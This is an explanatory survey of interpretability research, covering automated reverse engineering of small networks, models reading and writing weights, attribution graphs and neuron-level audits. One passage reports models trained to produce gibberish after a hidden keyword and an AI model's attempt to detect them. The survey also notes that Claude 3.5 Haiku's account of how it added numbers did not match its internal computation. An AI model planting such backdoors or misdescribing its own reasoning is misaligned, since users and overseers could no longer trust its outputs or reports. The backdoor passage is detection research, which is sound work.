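People who reverse engineer small networks already use language models for parts of the job. Alex, for example, used ChatGPT to list hash functions and Gemini to write an MD5 program. In 2026, researchers began to test how much of the rest a model can do. The results depend heavily on whether the model can run the network and whether the network was trained or hand-written. In most of the tests, the model has to name the rule or trace the mechanism rather than meet the strictest standard, which nobody appears to have met for ARC's 432-parameter network.

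### Programs from recurrent networks

Some earlier automation did not use language models. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that turns a small recurrent network into a Python program. MIPS runs the network on many sequences, records the hidden states, and tries to replace each one, a list of real numbers, with a few integers or bits. It then searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output.

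Suppose a network adds two binary numbers from right to left, reading one pair of digits at each step. It only has to store whether there is a carry, so its hidden states should fall into two groups, which can be labelled 0 and 1. Recording the next group and the output for each combination of group and digit pair gives a table with eight rows, which two formulas summarise. The output is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the carry are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of the three are.

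MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which received examples of each task instead of a network, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not. A MIPS program shows the rule and what the hidden state stores, but not which weights update it. The method depends on hidden states that form a regular pattern. The running maximum in ARC's network can take any positive value, so it would not fall into a few groups as the carry does.

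### Naming a game from its weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, write and edit the weights of other networks directly, without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming.

In Takehi and colleagues' first experiment, Astra had to name the game that a small network plays. They trained four networks on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway using reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights by trial and error to earn more reward. Each game uses a 10 × 10 grid. For each cell, the network receives five numbers, which represent the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The 500 inputs pass through two hidden layers of 32 neurons each to five outputs, one per action. Each network has 17,253 weights, including biases.

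Astra received the weights as text, along with labels for the five kinds of input. According to the prompt quoted in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026), it could not run the network, write code or use a calculator, and had to answer in a single reply. Astra named all four games and reported 99% confidence in its answer for Breakout.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each network. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each table, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The shuffled prompts contained the same numbers, so the models must have been using the numbers' arrangement. An older model, Claude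 Opus 4.5, appeared to be guessing, as it answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks.

Smaller models have some of this ability. Willison ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop, and it correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes each. But single runs can overstate a model's accuracy. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right 38% of the time over 132 attempts, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

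This tests a weak form of naming the rule, since the name of a game is much less informative than a description of how the network plays it. The inputs also reveal a lot about the game, as Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Of the 17,253 weights, 16,000 connect a known kind of object in a known cell to a neuron in the first layer. For each object and cell, one can square the 32 outgoing weights, add the squares and take the square root, then plot the results as a heatmap with a few lines of Python. In the Breakout network, the cells with large weights for the agent form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, they trace the corridors of the maze.

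The heatmap works because an input that is always zero has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves its weights near their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could do everything in the original post, and describes Astra's feat as superhuman mental arithmetic rather than superhuman research.

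Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment to find out whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole. Moles pop up in nine holes, and the agent has to walk to a mole and hit it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network, trained for less time, had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra incorrectly inferred that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it and avoids the "do nothing" action.

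In the second game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge the ship's bullets. Astra correctly described an agent that moves down past moving hazards towards a moving target, but every time it identified the game as Frogger and missed that the ship fires the hazards.

The third game is a shooter in which the agent is stuck on one row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three attempts, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the agent, since it never leaves its row, and correctly suggested shooting, with 64% confidence. In the other two attempts, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

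Astra could thus recover where things are in a game it had not met in this form, but mostly missed what the actions do.

### Sound arithmetic and familiar names

Networks without labelled inputs are a harder test. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, trained on five datasets. Opus had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompts did not name the dataset or classes. It had to say what the images showed and, in some versions, what each output meant, so the standard was again naming the rule.

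Opus was good at local calculations. For example, it worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations and keeps a running estimate of their variance. By default, this estimate starts at 1, and each training step replaces 10% of it with a new measurement. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, so estimates near 0.729 suggest three steps in which the measured variances were small.

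Opus also inferred that a network trained on Japanese characters had received greyscale images, although the prompt described the input as colour. A greyscale image has identical red, green and blue channels, so training changes their weights by the same amounts and the differences between channels stay as small as they were at the start. The network's weights fit this pattern, but so did those of two networks that Ahmed had trained on colour photographs of fast food. Opus then wrongly named the dataset as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

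The most informative control used CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Opus recognised the dataset from the weights, partly because the output weights separate these two groups. It could have identified what each output responds to either by following features from the pixels through the network or by remembering the standard class order.

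To separate these possibilities, Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles moved to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network's features, connections and 82% accuracy stayed the same. A reader who follows the features should still be able to recognise the vehicles, but one who relies on the standard order will give them animal names.

| Output | Actual class after renumbering | Class in the standard order |
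|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus again grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, a grouping that could only have come from the weights. But it described outputs 4, 5 and 7 as four-legged animals, and mistook the automobile and the truck for a deer and a horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got every one wrong. Its confidence that the dataset was CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 72%, but it never suggested that the order of the classes might have changed.

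Opus made a similar mistake with a network that was trained on satellite images and was 99.57% accurate. It concluded that the network classified photographs of animals. Opus correctly found that a "dark green" feature favoured one of the outputs, but it named that output "frog" when the class was trees.

Ahmed concludes that Opus combines real arithmetic with names from familiar datasets. There is less direct evidence about whether Opus can trace a computation through the network. Opus said it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the layers between them, and some of its claims about those layers failed when Ahmed checked them against the full weights. But Ahmed ran most conditions only once and never asked Opus to calculate the output for a specific image. It may be infeasible for anyone to follow 125,000 weights through a network in one reply without a calculator.

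### Turning a written network back into a program

Models do much better on networks that another model has written. Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout network from scratch, in one reply and without tools. That network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million training steps. The baseline was probably weak, since other researchers have reported 679 with better-tuned training, though possibly under different scoring rules. In three repeats by Goworek and colleagues, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

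Goworek and colleagues then asked two agents, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, to translate one of Astra's networks into Python. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as code. Each worked separately and had the network's weights and the game's rules. They could use Python to analyze the weights, but the researchers told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus about six.

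Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The agents also agreed on the mechanism, down to what individual neurons do, and it matched the design Astra had described when writing the network. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks.

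However, Astra wrote this network without using gradient descent. It devised a strategy and then chose weights to carry it out, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. A trained network of this kind uses nearly all its weights, and its typical weight is about 0.08 in size, compared with 10 for the non-zero weights in Astra's network. The four-minute result is therefore not comparable with the 24 hours people spent on Casper's trained networks. A closer comparison is the Jane Street puzzle, another hand-written network.

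The agents also translated three weaker Breakout networks by other models, including one that scored just 1 point. They reproduced every mistake in the states that the researchers tested, so they were not simply recognising a good way to play. When they received Astra's network without any information about the game, they still wrote programs that matched its outputs, and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid.

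Writing a network's weights directly is harder for tasks that no simple program can solve. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that classifies handwritten digits, without giving it access to the images. Its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same design gives 97%.

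### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

If an explanation covers everything important about a mechanism, it should be possible to build a similar network from the explanation alone. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had agents write transformers, without any training, for 13 algorithmic tasks such as multiplication and sorting. The agents could test and revise each version. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two networks for each task, and all 26 were right on all 2,000 new examples.

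Most of the networks carry out well-known algorithms. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, by repeatedly replacing them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. The network does this with a block of three ReLU neurons repeated 1,000 times.

Mehta and colleagues then had Opus describe the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of Opus received the description and the task, but not the network. It rebuilt each of the 13 networks twice, with 100% accuracy each time.

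This accuracy is weak evidence for the descriptions, because Opus had already written perfect networks from the tasks alone. The networks' sizes are better evidence. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals when Opus had the description and 2,043 times as many when it didn't, so the descriptions conveyed a good deal about how the compact versions work. The test is meant to check whether the descriptions capture the mechanism, but two networks of similar size could still differ in their details, and all the originals were hand-written.

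### Agents that run experiments

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so that analysis tools could be tested on hand-written networks. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. One program computes the fraction of letters up to each position that are x. It marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to that position. For the letters c, x, a, the marks are 0, 1, 0 and the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the transformer, an MLP can do the marking and an attention head can do the averaging.

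Weights from Tracr do not look like those of trained networks, so an analysis tool may succeed on them and fail on trained ones. A later collection, InterpBench, addresses this by training new transformers to follow the same programs. The training makes each component perform its assigned role and penalises contributions from components without a role. The resulting weights look more natural, and the mechanism is still known.

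*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can explain 163 components from 84 of these transformers. For each component, the agent looks at activations and attention patterns, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and writes an experiment to test it. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another, up to a limit of three. For the MLP that marks x, a suitable test swaps its activations between an x and another letter and checks whether the outputs change as if the letters had been swapped.

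The agents could run the network and change its activations, and they were expected to trace the mechanism. The researchers told them which components belonged to the circuit, so they didn't have to find it. To explain a component, they had to give its role but not work out how its individual weights produce that role.

| Model | Right category of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right description of the task | Code that ran without errors |
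|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because there were only five categories and always choosing the most common one would have been right for 44% of components. All four models now have newer successors, which might do better.

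The agents had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. In a sample that people checked by hand, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agents had observed. The more common mistakes were planning a test that covered only part of the hypothesis and writing code that did not run. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half its code failed.

Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but no fixed procedure. It described the tasks just as accurately, but tested its explanations by changing activations inside the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

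A good score on small networks may not carry over to larger ones. Khan and colleagues also asked three of the models to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B, a language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini only one, although Gemini had given the best descriptions on the small transformers. Gemini often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

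### Ordinary interpretability, done by a model

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, was impressed by Takehi and colleagues' results. In a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, he describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky".

Much of the evidence supports this view, because Astra often had the same tools as a human researcher. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, went through the experiments and listed what Astra could use in each. Here is a selection:

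| Task | Weights | Python | Could run the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a network's game | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | No | No, but had a record of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Identify a small transformer's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 right |
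| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes, but saw only attention patterns | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Yes, 50 times | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra's success in finding copying heads is probably the best evidence that it can trace part of a mechanism in a trained network. These attention heads attend to earlier text and make the same characters more likely to come next. Astra found them by multiplying tables of weights, a method that human researchers had published and that the prompt did not mention. According to Maier, it identified exactly the right heads in all three transformers. Finding these heads still leaves most of each transformer unexplained.

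The improvement in mathematics attracted the most attention. The language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Astra's prompt mentioned this as a possible problem. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, compared the activations they produced, and found a direction in them associated with repetition. It then edited 0.016% of the weights to weaken that direction. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33%, which accounts for most of the increase in the score.

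ZhiW (2026) explains in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this is close to an existing technique called activation steering. Suppose a layer multiplies its activations a by a table of weights W. If an edit replaces W with W − v·uᵀ, where v and u are fixed lists of numbers, the output changes from W·a to W·a − (u·a)·v. The edit shifts the output along v by an amount that depends on the current activations. Steering normally adds such a shift while the model runs, whereas Astra built it into the weights.

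Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a tampered language model by reading weights as text, without code or any way to run the models. They trained pairs of 190-million-parameter models and taught one of each pair to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked out the altered model in all ten attempts when the tampering ran throughout training. When the tampering came afterwards, it succeeded in seven of ten, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

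### Repairing damaged networks

Finding a fault in a network requires some of the same skills as explaining it, and success is easier to score. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) collected 42 trained networks with up to 230 million parameters and had an agent plant two or three bugs in each, changing at most 3% of the weights. They then gave the damaged network to another agent without telling it that anything was wrong. This second agent had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, but could not use gradients.

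The best agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, and at least 75% in 30 or 31 of the 42 networks. Most of the 19 models in the study averaged between 10% and 38%.

The agents usually located the bugs, but often undid correct repairs that had not yet improved the score. If two layers are broken, repairing one may not raise the score until the other is repaired too, so an agent that keeps only the edits that raise the score will undo a correct repair. Some models did much better with more time. Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

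The benchmark measures recovered performance, so it does not directly test any of the three standards of explanation. An agent may notice that a group of weights looks out of place without knowing what the network does with them. It could also find a repair by trial and error, which becomes easier the more often it can run the network. *WeightBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, raises the same concern. Its tasks include reading weights as well as repairing them, and recognising when a requested change is impossible.

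## What changes when the network is a large language model

Researchers who explain a large language model follow much the same steps as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did with the digit classifier, from choosing a behaviour to testing a complete hypothesis. Each step is harder, partly because the model is much bigger and partly because it has no single task.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score for how likely that token is to come next. There is no general rule for the correct next token, so researchers pick a narrow behaviour whose answer they know, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Their explanation covers that behaviour only on the kind of prompt they tested, and may fail when the same question is worded differently.

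A large language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Modular addition had 113² = 12,769 input pairs. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows 50,257²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and testing them at a million per second would take about three million years.

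Nor can anyone look through the weights. The table gives the time it would take to spend one second on each.

| Network | Parameters | Time at one second per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's second-largest-number network | 432 | 7 minutes |
| Modular addition | About 225,000 | 2.6 days |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 4 years |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 254 years |

All 432 weights in ARC's network serve one task, whereas a language model uses the same weights for French grammar, Python and arithmetic. A component that matters for one behaviour usually matters for others too, which makes ablations harder to interpret. This is probably part of why Li and Subramani found that performance on a task fell almost as much when they removed another task's circuit as when they removed the task's own.

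### A circuit for one kind of sentence

For several years, the standard example of reverse engineering in a language model was a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with the indirect object, "Mary". This task does have a simple rule, which is to give the name that has occurred only once.

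Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers another group of heads away from "John". Those heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output.

The measure was the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. It was 3.10, or 87% of the original, with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. Ablating the main name-copying heads reduced the difference by only about 5%, because other heads then did the copying. Unlike the detectors in the digit classifier, a component in GPT-2 can perform most of a task even though removing it has little effect on the output.

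The circuit covers one sentence pattern in a small model that was already three years old, and it explains little of what the MLPs do. It is also specific to that network, since another model has different heads. Schiffman looked for what several models share on this task. In six language models from four families, the computation passes through a small set of directions at each of two places, and a linear map that predicts the second set from the first also works across model families.

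### Attribution graphs

Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, are an attempt to explain how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features does not show. Each graph covers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

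They analysed a replacement model, a copy of the original in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the transcoder to reproduce the original MLPs' outputs while using few features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. To explain a prompt, the researchers:

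1. run the original model and record its attention weights and MLP outputs;
2. run the replacement model with the same attention weights, adding whatever its features got wrong at each layer, so that the final output matches exactly;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the logits;
4. drop the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand;
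5. change some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is possible because fixing the attention weights (and the scaling factors between layers) makes the contributions additive. If feature s has activation aₛ and connects to feature t with weight wₛₜ, then

input to t = Σₛ aₛ·wₛₜ + corrections + constant

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph runs from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

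Anthropic reported that understanding such a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. If each prompt takes three hours, whether or not the attempt succeeds, each insight takes about twelve hours on average. Explaining Casper's digit classifier took 24 hours, but that explanation covered the last layers' behaviour on every image in the dataset.

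The insights are also partial. Without the corrections in the second step, the replacement model agreed with the original's output only about half the time, and paths that run through a correction are unexplained. The attention weights are copied from the original, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does, which was the main question in the indirect-object circuit.

The hours needed per prompt have since become less of a limit. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that a team at the interpretability company Goodfire had AI agents trace paths between neurons in as many as 100,000 attribution graphs. That number doesn't measure how often the agents reach a correct explanation.

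### Addition and grammar in large models

Modular addition offers a direct test of whether a mechanism from a small network also occurs in a large one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for rotations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three general language models. They limited the sums to two numbers from 0 to 99 so they could run all 10,000 pairs, though only in a fixed wording.

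They found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a straight line and partly as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a kind of helix. The sum 36 + 59 shows how the parts help with addition. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The neighbouring answers 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95 on this circle but 36 degrees from it on the circle with period 10. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which has the same position as 95 on every circle.

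In GPT-J, attention heads bring both helices to the last position, MLPs in the middle layers produce the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish how the MLPs turn two helices into one, and Nanda and colleagues had left the same gap in their explanation of a much smaller network. Later work is closing this gap with a different approach. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study that identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition in base 10.

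Anthropic's attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a similar division of the calculation. One path estimates the sum, another finds the last digit from 6 and 9, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one, so asking a model for its method is no substitute for examining its internal computation.

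Studying the small network helped here because it produced a hypothesis precise enough to test, and researchers found the circles in models tens of thousands of times larger. But addition is a favourable case, because it has an exact rule and a known mathematical structure even when a language model does it.

Grammar has neither to the same degree, and Schiffman's method for finding algorithmic cores doesn't need them. It searches for directions along which activations vary a lot and which also affect the output. Schiffman applied it to subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The output to explain was a single score:

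(logit of "are" + logit of "were") − (logit of "is" + logit of "was")

In all six models, one direction was enough to control subject-verb agreement. A prompt's position along this direction predicts the score almost linearly. Removing the direction makes agreement worse, and reversing the prompt's position along it makes the model prefer the wrong verb form. When the direction is reversed throughout, the models write whole passages with singular and plural swapped.

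Schiffman first tried this comparison on three one-layer transformers trained on the same four-symbol sequences. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Yet the cores carried the same information, with correlations of about 0.99, and followed the same dynamics.

The agreement direction encodes whether the verb should be singular or plural. Identifying this direction does not explain how a model finds the subject in a phrase such as "The keys to the old cabinet", where the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. A single direction also has much less structure than the rotations in the modular-addition cores.

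### Training a language model to have small circuits

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, takes a different approach by training language models to be easier to explain. The researchers trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, so the model is less able to spread one computation over many neurons.

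They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that still met a fixed performance standard when everything else was mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

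Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a nested list. An attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high enough. But two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, though they did not predict how often.

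A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, making the model larger improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In preliminary work, they also began training sparse models with connections to an existing ordinary model, so that the sparse model might help to explain the ordinary one.

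### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

Replacement models and sparse training both assume that the neurons of an ordinary language model are too tangled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this assumption, which he had helped establish, is mostly wrong. At OpenAI, he and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and he started a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same result as more than 1,000 neurons with good explanations and a vast majority whose explanations did not fit.

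Cammarata's new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

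The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, of which something like 100,000 are not yet understood. Describing every pole in 30 words would take about 100 million words.

#### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who compared only the texts that activate the finished neuron might call it a mixture. Cammarata counts it as one job, and uses the term recursive generalisation for the way an original job extends to related ones. The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the ship *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise, and includes it partly because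 early readers wanted a number.

The best-known counterexample to the idea that individual neurons are readable was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards, which cats, cars, foxes and some flames share, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata also retrained the model with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Neurons that had detected curves at particular angles gave way to neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops. These were not the arbitrary mixtures that would be expected if networks packed unrelated features together when they had too few neurons.

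These experiments weaken the case for superposition in the neurons of image models, but they don't affect the finding that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed five features into two numbers. Consistent with both findings, Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. In Qwen3-32B, for example, 1.6 million neurons write to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token.

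#### Testing the descriptions

AI agents write the descriptions. One agent looks at a neuron's activations, proposes what the neuron does, examines the neurons it connects to and searches for counterexamples. A second agent, which has no access to the neuron, then uses only the description to try to write text that will activate it. DeepTech reports a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions the test could assess, 76% of the new texts strongly activated the neuron, as did 11% of texts on similar subjects that should not have activated it.

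Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more detail on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, which corresponds to giving the actual next token about 6% less probability on average. The strongest 7.8% of activations are therefore enough to keep the loss close to its original value, and the descriptions cover these activations.

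Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second use for "tornado". They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model that had read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
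- **Simulation.** Activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis.** Agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison for the detection test, because few random passages will activate a neuron for Colorado. The simulation test is harder and more informative, because the predicted activations have to work in place of the neuron's real ones inside the model. But it covers only strong activations of one neuron at a time. If simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, their errors could build up from layer to layer, as errors did in the compact proofs.

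#### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the token "John" more likely, both after a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although the texts that activate it suggest a mix of computer security and the Bible. An automatic description of those texts does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

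They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons can be interpreted individually because they represent something related to the fact, but no single neuron contains the answer.

Some behaviours need very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* tracked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B over ten million prompts and grouped those that often influenced the output together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing these six changed the predictions after "an" by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, except four that are always active, changed the predictions by only 0.053.

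#### Replies and countermeasurements

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

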